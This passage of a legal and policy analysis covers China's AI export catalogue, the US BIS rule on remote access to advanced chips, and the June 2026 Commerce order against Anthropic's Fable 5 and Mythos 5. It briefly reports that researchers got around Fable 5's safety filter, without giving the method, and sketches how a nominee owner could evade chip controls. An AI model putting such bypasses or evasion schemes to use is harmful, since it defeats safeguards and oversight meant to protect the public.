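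Under the October rules, a company in the same position would have to register when it transferred its technology to a Singaporean entity, and again if a foreign buyer took control of technology still in China. Officials would learn of the deal beforehand instead of having to unwind it afterward. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says updating the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

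### Published models and future releases

The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong concludes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not covered despite its ranking, because DeepSeek has published the complete weights under the permissive MIT licence. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are not covered either, even though both models are over the size threshold.

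If a restricted model is still private when the catalogue takes effect in November 2026, its developer will apparently need a licence to publish the weights, but no more licences once the model is public. The ministry includes open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that can use an automatic licence. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that past releases are excluded and future ones are eligible for automatic licences.

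The effect of the licence requirement depends on whether the ministry can refuse. The ministry promises that automatic licences will "basically" allow companies to export as soon as they file. If it keeps that promise, companies will in effect only have to notify it. But once a government requires a licence, it can tighten the procedure without writing a new rule. The American rule, by contrast, did not control published model weights, and developers could publish them without asking anyone first.

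The ministry's registration form is also poorly suited to open releases. It asks for the recipient, the destination and the expected value. A developer that posts weights online has an unknown number of recipients in nearly every country and may earn nothing from them directly. The ministry could accept "everyone" as an answer, but it has reason to state that it does.

Companies often publish a model's weights but keep back the training data or a stronger version that they sell as a service. The exclusion covers what is already public, so the stronger version presumably remains controlled. It is less clear whether the controls apply when a Chinese company privately improves a published model with 2 trillion parameters and licenses the result to a foreign customer. BIS had set a numerical limit on how much extra training such a model could receive before it needed a licence, but Rong's account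 of the Chinese thresholds contains no equivalent.

Publishing a model trained on core data may not exempt it from the ban, because the catalogue offers no licences for prohibited technology, not even automatic ones. Once the ban took effect, the developer probably could not publish such a model at all, though it could argue that a model it had published earlier was already public.

### From the July talks to the first registrations

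Chinese officials had considered going further. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank. FDD compared the idea to the American order against Anthropic the month before. Reuters later reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

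Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, with nothing decided at that stage. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* puts more weight on ownership and data. It says regulators asked companies how to keep Western buyers from acquiring China's technology and leading start-ups, and discussed limits on transferring important training data abroad.

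The companies had a commercial reason to resist. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, many foreign developers use Chinese models because they can download and adapt them, and industry participants reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad.

The October draft suggests such arguments had some effect. It does not restrict hosted access to restricted models, and it makes open release easy, at least on paper. The ministry says it consulted leading companies beforehand. Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng who took part gave a similar account in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, posted on 22 October by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. They say the drafters kept adjusting the AI entries to developments in the industry and adopted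 many of the companies' suggestions. According to the post, companies are now more concerned with whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

The same post reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, had completed registration, then released technology as open source and licensed it for use overseas. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The claim therefore rests on one post, from an account close to the government, that was meant to reassure companies and foreign observers.

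Stan's headline, like much of the English coverage, describes the companies as "cleared". The Chinese wording says only that they carried out the registration formalities, which fits a duty to file better than a system of approval. If the report is right, the ministry expects companies to register open releases as well as private licensing deals during the interim period. The report does not show how the ministry will handle licences later.

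Yuyuan Tantian does not name the models or other technology that the two companies registered. If V4-Pro's published weights were already exempt, as Rong argues, DeepSeek did not need to register it. The company may have registered a newer model or an agent, or it may have filed out of caution because it had to judge for itself what the list covers.

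## Controls on remote use of advanced chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. By 2026, sales to companies elsewhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China also required a licence, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand could not buy the chips without one. But it could still rent them from a Thai data-centre owner. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that export controls did not stop the rental because the owner kept the chips and BIS had long held that cloud computing was outside the Export Administration Regulations.

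*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of getting Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using more of it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began listing countries with black markets that moved chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work. It also began a second list, of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely, although that use was legal.

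The government had already made two attempts to deal with remote use. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. No final rule appears to have followed. The proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. The second attempt, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to an item as well as its movement. The bill is therefore also relevant to whether using a hosted model is already an export. According to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026.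 It was still not law in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says that by then some Chinese companies were asking data centres abroad about reserving capacity in case the bill gained momentum.

BIS issued its rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the Federal Register published it. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies before the public has commented, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Commerce had earlier shelved its own drafts, including one on sales to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen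 a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The term comes from an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, according to a footnote. Only the term has changed, so "advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips, and the rule does not depend on anyone building a superhuman model.

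### Who needs a licence

The rule applies to the chips and servers, and only indirectly to the rental. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that the hardware is going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a covered customer. Covered customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the data centres as being in embargoed countries, but what matters is where the customer has its headquarters.)

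If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to obtain a licence. The EAR count a change of end use within a country as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks, so a rule about goods also covers a service. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule applies whether or not the company now holding the chips took part in the original sale. It also applies when a foreign manufacturer builds American chips into its own servers, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content is not available.

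BIS will judge applications case by case. This policy is less strict than the presumption of denial that most foreign companies would have faced for model weights under the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule.

### How many chips are "significant"

The rule sets the threshold at more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts.

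Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The fastest versions of the newer B300 each do about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives 60,000 TPP per chip. About 200 of them reach the threshold, fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks contain.

A cluster of 760 H200s is small for a company that trains large models. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, the chips would together do about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The efficient model in the previous section's example, which needs 5.4 × 10^24 operations, would take about seven months. The threshold therefore leaves out a start-up renting a few dozen chips, but it applies well before a customer has enough chips to train one of the largest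 models in a reasonable time.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings that work together. The count covers "linked data centres", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. This matters most for training, because the chips constantly exchange results and need fast connections. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide between separate sites. A Chinese company could rent 150 B300s at each of five unconnected sites, run a copy of its finished model at each, and perhaps stay below the threshold everywhere.

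It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H200s from the same operator. Each uses about 4.7 million TPP, but together they use over 14 million. BIS's summary refers to supplying "companies" in the plural, while its description of the licence requirement refers to "an entity", so a cautious operator will add up the three companies' use. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

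### Headquarters and ultimate parent

A company registered outside China is still a covered customer if its headquarters are in China. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. A Singapore subsidiary is also covered if its ultimate parent is run from Shanghai. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

Meeting either half of the test is enough, so on a literal reading, a company headquartered in Shanghai is covered even if its ultimate parent is American.

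The test applies only to companies, so a French company without a Chinese parent can let its Chinese engineers use as many rented chips as it likes.

Minority shareholdings are harder to assess. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, which is a wider inquiry than the licence requirement. A Chinese fund with 20 percent of a Singapore company is not ordinarily its parent, but the operator still has to check whether the fund controls the company in some other way. The remote-access rule, as BIS summarises it, depends on identifying an ultimate parent, so an operator might have no clear answer if two unrelated Chinese companies together hold a majority but neither does alone. The suspended Affiliates Rule is more mechanical because it adds stakes together.

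A Chinese start-up with no Chinese parent may also stop being a covered customer if it moves its real headquarters to Singapore, as the agent developer Manus did in 2025, even if its founders and engineers stay the same. An operator would have to judge whether the headquarters had really moved.

### Existing contracts and recommender systems

Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. Even an operator that applies promptly could miss the deadline if BIS does not decide in time.

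An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is a strange sanction for a licensing rule, since it threatens the operator's future supply of chips without plainly declaring the existing service illegal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable. Operators relied on BIS's published opinions when they signed many of the contracts for those deployments, so they can reasonably complain if BIS now treats the deals as suspect from the start.

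The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products for shoppers or videos for users of a social network. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can also train language models. ByteDance, for example, runs very large recommendation feeds and also develops AI models. If it rented 1,000 B300s for recommendations and used them at night to train a language model, the data centre's operator might see only that the chips were busy. To rely safely on the exemption, an operator would need a contract that limits how the chips are used and a way to check what the customer is running. Customers may object to such checks because their software and data are often confidential.

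### The five extra countries

The second main part of the rule adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there might end up with someone not allowed to have them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

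This requirement depends on the destination and applies even below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A supplier needs a licence to sell 50 covered chips to a Thai hospital group for the group's own research, even if the group never rents out computing time.

The destination licence requirement does not apply to buyers that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same servers. The exclusion does not extend to the control on remote access, so a deal to rent 1,000 B300s in the American company's Malaysian data centre to a Chinese model developer would still need a licence.

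BIS gives little public evidence for its choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule contains no country-by-country account of diversion and does not show how much of the problem better enforcement of the existing controls could have solved.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Singapore customer

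Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 2,000 H200s. A company registered in Singapore asks to rent 900 of them for a year. Its directors live in Singapore and it pays from a Singapore bank. Its only shareholder is a Cayman holding company, which belongs to a software company headquartered in Hangzhou.

The operator first has to trace the customer's ownership. The Singapore registration shows the Cayman company, so the operator has to ask who owns the Cayman company. Once it finds the owner in Hangzhou, it knows the customer is covered.

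It then calculates the total TPP. At 15,800 each, 900 H200s come to about 14.2 million, which is above the threshold. It must also check whether the customer is renting from any linked data centre and whether other covered customers use the same site. If the customer cut its order to 750 chips, the total would fall to about 11.9 million, and the deal would not trigger the remote-access control by itself.

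The operator next considers the customer's purpose. If the customer wants the chips only for a commercial recommender system, the exemption may apply, and the operator should keep evidence. If the customer wants to train or run a general AI model, the operator needs a licence for the change of use before turning on the service. If the service had begun in October 2026, the operator would instead have until 17 February to get the licence.

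If the operator has to buy the 900 chips first, the supplier needs a licence too, because Malaysia is one of the five countries and the buyer is not American. The supplier must also ask about the operator's customers, because it cannot knowingly send chips that will serve the Hangzhou company above the threshold unless a licence covers that use. In practice, the operator will have to tell the chip seller who its customer is, even though it may see the seller as only a business partner.

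To hide its involvement, the Hangzhou company could pay a Singaporean acquaintance to set up a company in her own name, then send that company money under a consulting contract and receive the account passwords in return. Corporate records would show a Singaporean owner and no parent company. The rule would still cover the deal, because it includes computing power that a data centre provides indirectly, but to catch it, the operator would have to notice that a company with two employees and no products was spending millions on chips.

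Resellers can create a similar problem even without a false owner. The Johor operator might rent all 2,000 chips to an Indonesian cloud company, which rents 900 of them to another reseller, which serves Hangzhou. Each company knows its immediate customer but may not know anyone else in the chain. The operator can require resellers to name their customers and to pass the same duty along, but it depends on their answers. Payments and network connections from China would be warning signs, although a virtual private network can disguise the connections. Under the EAR's definition of knowledge, an operator that deliberately ignores such signs has a much weaker defence than one deceived by its customer.

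### The case for the rule and the problem of enforcement

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones, with some justification. A developer doesn't need to own chips to train a model on them. If selling 2,000 chips to a Hangzhou company would endanger national security, renting them to it for two years could do much the same. BIS is specifically worried about models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

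Compute customers are also easier to check than chatbot users. A company that rents 760 advanced chips spends a lot of money and usually negotiates a contract, whereas a chatbot provider may have millions of customers who each pay $20 a month or nothing. An operator can afford a few hours of a lawyer's time to look into a customer renting that many chips, and the threshold limits the number of these checks. The operator can also cut off a remote customer's access at any time, which is impossible with a smuggled chip.

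BIS has few ways to see who is using a computer in Johor. Customs records show that the chips reached Malaysia, and an inspector can count them, but neither will show whose program is running. The operator has the records that would help show this, but it earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate. High prices add to the temptation not to investigate. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that a B300 rack was selling on the black market for $2.8 million.

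The suspicions around Megaspeed, a Singapore company, show how little the government may know about where even physical chips go. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If officials struggle to trace a shipment of servers, they will find it harder to identify who logged in to one. Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule does not name Megaspeed as its cause.

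BIS has tried to make up for this by pressuring governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It can also add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List. These threats could persuade Malaysia to inspect data centres itself, but carrying them out could equally punish many honest companies for the actions of a few dishonest ones.

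Stanciuc observes that BIS built its powers around physical goods, so it is also legally unclear whether the agency can police cloud deals at all. The rule avoids claiming that the rental itself is an export by treating a new use of the chips as a transfer. But an operator could argue that it has transferred nothing if the same company still owns the chip, the chip has not moved, and only the tenant has changed. The House bill would give BIS clearer legal authority, but while Congress is considering it, an operator could cite it as a sign that BIS does not already have that power.

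The wider policy is not entirely consistent either. In January 2026, the government published terms in the Federal Register (2026) for licensing sales of H200-class chips to China. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai while a data centre operator in Johor is still waiting for permission to rent it the same chips. Both routes now go through BIS, which rentals did not before November.

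### Refusing Chinese customers altogether

Some evidence suggests that companies are going further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report of 26 November that sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, that they will supply none if any of the computing power goes to Chinese companies. CNBC attributed this to two people familiar with the matter. The rule allows rentals below 12,000,000 TPP, exempts recommender systems and offers a licence for the rest, so such a condition removes three lawful ways to serve a Chinese customer.

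Nvidia's limits had been looser a few weeks earlier, before BIS issued the rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a requirement that cloud customers earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Stan instead reports that Nvidia refused customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Under either version, a neocloud could still get much of its business from Chinese customers.

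A seller has good reason to ban a neocloud from renting any computing power to Chinese companies. The amount rented can change every day, so without a total ban the seller would have to keep checking whether it had passed the threshold. A total ban is also easier to write into a contract, since having any Chinese customer is a breach. The ban hurts the neocloud more than the seller, because the neocloud loses customers while the seller can look for another buyer. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally intended for data centres serving Chinese companies.

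A neocloud that has promised to serve no Chinese companies must still find out who its customers are. It has to trace the Singapore company in the example to Hangzhou, and a nominee owner can fool it just as easily. It may even have to check more customers than the rule requires, because the ban also covers small ones.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one news report with two unnamed sources. The report describes what sellers have demanded, but not how many neoclouds have agreed or have cut anyone off. It is also about Chinese companies, and there appear to be no reports of operators turning away Chinese citizens who work for companies elsewhere. Operators have no reason under the rule to do so.

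## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its legal basis

In June 2026, the Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as enough to require an export licence. It lifted the order within three weeks, before any court could rule on it. The order went further than the chip rule of that November, which BIS wrote to avoid having to call renting a computer an export.

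### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter of 12 June and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. This included deemed exports, so the company also needed a licence to give its own foreign staff in the United States access to the models. The requirement applied at once and "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded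 it in another letter.

The sentence covers foreign destinations as well as foreign persons. If answering a prompt counts as exporting the model, Anthropic needed a licence to serve even an American citizen in Paris. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order more narrowly, as barring access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States.

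In theory, Anthropic could have applied for licences, but BIS reviews applications under the provision Lutnick cited with a presumption of denial. The text of the provision also tells applicants to include everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user involved. For a hospital in Toronto, Anthropic would have had no such use or user to describe. It would also have needed an enormous number of applications, since by its own account it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

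The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the models' release. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for everyone that night.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that redirect questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but that they activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, through Project Glasswing.

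A filter therefore separated Fable 5, the public product, from Mythos 5, the restricted one. Anyone who bypassed it might get some of what Anthropic had reserved for the Glasswing group, which is probably why Lutnick's letter covered both models.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as Anthropic confirmed in a later statement that MLex (2026) summarises.

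The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the bypass had turned up a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

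A second explanation for the order comes from a single-source report, mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company. Which explanation is right affects the legal argument, because a fear of distillation supports treating any heavy use of the model as a way of taking it, whereas a fear of hacking advice is about particular answers.

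### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and requested a response by 26 June. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk and the technical evaluations behind it, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide. It is unclear whether they received a written response.

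BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026).

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had taken his concerns to the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is in another part of the Commerce Department. His answer did not include the center's findings about this model.

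The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how officials could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily under the president's June 2026 executive order, which allows developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler replied that any developer thinking of staying away now knows that BIS can restrict the spread of its models, so on his account the letter to Anthropic also serves as a warning to its competitors.

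### The two authorities Lutnick cited

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two authorities in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and a provision of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.22(b). Some websites have also connected the order to a third statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, as in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Cites 10 USC 3252 to Fight Export Directive*. That statute covers supply-chain risk in military procurement, and the lawyers who analysed the letter do not mention it as a basis for the order. The confusion probably comes from Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

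Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, gives Commerce good support for the form of the order. It allows the Secretary to use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

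But the power extends only to technology that the government has already identified under subsection (a) of the same section. Under that subsection, the president leads an interagency process in coordination with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, and the process must include a public comment period. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) similarly described the new law as in effect requiring a regular interagency process.

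Kessler's answer does not deal with this. He may be right that other departments need not approve an is-informed letter, and nothing in 744.22(b) says they must. But under section 4817, the agencies have to do their work earlier, when they identify something as an emerging technology. Commerce could perhaps say that the agencies had already identified advanced AI in general, but neither the public accounts of the letter nor Kessler's reported testimony refers to such a decision. The four House members asked about this, although they cited the wrong paragraph.

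The paragraph they cited, (b)(2)(B), requires the Secretary, when setting the level of control, to consider which countries already face export restrictions and the technology's likely uses and users. The order treats Canada the same as North Korea, so it shows little sign of either consideration.

The agencies must also consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and whether a control would limit its spread. These factors bear on a choice that Hoefer thinks the government is making without saying so. It could restrict only models that add to what an adversary can already do with others, or any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence, that other public models could find the same flaws, matters only under the first approach. Hoefer also takes the second seriously, because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread and waiting for proof may mean acting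 too late. Section 4817 does not forbid the second approach, but an agency that must consider whether a control will work can hardly ignore the alternatives on the market.

The other authority fits less well. BIS introduced its military-intelligence controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Under 744.22(b), it may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence of a covered country. The covered countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those in two further country groups, which include Iran and North Korea.

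The definitions are also narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Other government intelligence organisations come under a different section. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of a military-intelligence end user. A Brazilian bank that uses Fable 5 to check its own software fits neither definition.

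Commerce's best reply is that the provision covers those organisations "wherever located" and extends to diversion. A GRU officer could open an account from Lisbon under a Portuguese name. If Anthropic can't tell that account from a genuine Portuguese one, every foreign account carries some risk, and a licence requirement for Russia alone would achieve very little.

This explains why Commerce might want a worldwide rule, but such a rule stretches the provision's wording. "Specific exports" means very little if it can include every export to everybody. The argument would also apply to American customers, since the same officer could use a stolen American identity. The provision would more naturally support a licence requirement for customers with some link to the named countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but says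 that a worldwide requirement on these grounds, whatever the use, is unprecedented.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

An export licence requirement affects a company only if it exports something. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control: the model's weights, the dangerous content in some of its answers, or any use of the model. The table applies each to the same five people. "Controlled answer" here means an answer containing technology that needs a licence for France.

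| Person | Control on weights | Control on certain answers | Control on any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| American customer in Chicago | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| French customer in Chicago | No licence | Licence for a controlled answer | Licence |
| French customer in Paris | No licence | Licence for a controlled answer | Licence |
| American customer in Paris | No licence | Licence for a controlled answer | Licence, on the letter's wording |
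| French engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights | Licence | Licence for a controlled answer | Licence |

Anthropic had to act as if the last column were the law. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control laws because it targets the "mere usage" of a model.

In the case of the customer in Paris, three BIS opinions suggest that Anthropic has not sent the model out of the United States.

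In the first, from January 2009, BIS put cloud computing outside the EAR and told the provider that it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. However, Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist certain foreign missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even if they export nothing. For the missile rule, BIS told the provider to consider where a user was located, but still did not require it to ask about nationality.

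The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers a service closer to a chatbot, in which customers use programs on a server through an online store. Some of these programs were encryption software, which BIS restricts when the buyer is a foreign government. BIS said that the customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software" and no basis for requiring a licence, even when the user is a foreign government. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterwards, thought this completed the guidance on how companies could offer cloud services abroad without export licences. If a foreign government can use restricted encryption software on an American server without a licence, it is hard to see why a private user in Paris would need one to use Fable 5.

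The French customer in Chicago is a different case because a deemed export does not have to cross a border. It does require Anthropic to "release" technology or source code to her. Harvard Law Review cites BIS's 2016 explanation of that word, under which briefly seeing an item or having potential access to technology is not necessarily a release, because neither reveals the technology itself. Fable 5's reply does not reveal the weights or the code to her. Harvard Law Review concludes that if this is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

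The deemed export rule's exclusion of object code supports the same conclusion. Giving a compiled program to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, and a Fable 5 customer doesn't even receive the program.

In January 2011, BIS issued an opinion to a cloud provider that had asked whether it needed deemed export licences for its foreign IT administrators, who could see technology that customers had stored on its servers. BIS answered that the provider makes no deemed export because it "is not an 'exporter'" (quoted by BSA, a software industry group, in 2023). Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) reports that other lawyers found this hard to reconcile with the concept of a deemed export, which applies to a person who makes technology available to a foreigner without sending it anywhere. The firm also noted that BIS had left the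 responsibility with the customers, the only remaining possible exporters.

The 2011 opinion does not help Anthropic much with its own engineers, because the administrators in that case had access to other companies' technology, while Anthropic would be showing its staff its own weights. The order's legal basis is strongest here, since both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review regard the weights as technology, or probably so. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule also classified them as technology, under 4E091 (the E marks the technology group of the control list). Anthropic could argue that weights are more like object code, because a computer runs them and no human can read them. The deemed-export rule would then not cover even its engineers, but no published analysis of the letter goes that far. Many of the company's employees presumably would use the models as customers do, without handling the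 weights, and for them the argument about release is the same as for the customer in Chicago.

Another argument for Anthropic looks weaker. Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable 5 might fall outside the EAR as widely disseminated software. Huge numbers of people had used the model, but none had a copy. The lack of copies helps Anthropic show that it exported nothing, but also makes it hard to say that the software was published.

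Mayer Brown argues that the pending Remote Access Security Act supports the older reading, since Congress would not need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and this one had passed only the House.

Each opinion also applies only to its applicant's facts, and the services they covered differ from a modern model. Those services ran a program on data the customer supplied, while a model can give the customer technical knowledge that was not in the prompt. In 2014, BIS denied any export of software but wrote in the same sentence that "there may be export of technology in this context".

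### Distillation and controlled answers

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the general case for the government, which is that export controls have always applied to intangible technology and software, and that an advanced model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The statute is broad. Mayer Brown quotes its definition of technology as information, "in tangible or intangible form", necessary for developing, producing or using an item. According to the Harvard Law Review, Congress also seems to have accepted BIS's power to count deemed exports as exports, even though nothing leaves the country. Judges are often reluctant to overrule the executive on national security, which might have helped Commerce more than the wording of its regulations.

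The definition still requires the information to be necessary for something. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not say which controlled items the two models were necessary for. (The EAR do mention "models" among the forms that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and refers to something else.)

Commerce could argue that using a model amounts to taking it, because a model can be distilled from its outputs. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories distil its models, which makes it awkward for the company to insist that nothing of value leaves its servers.

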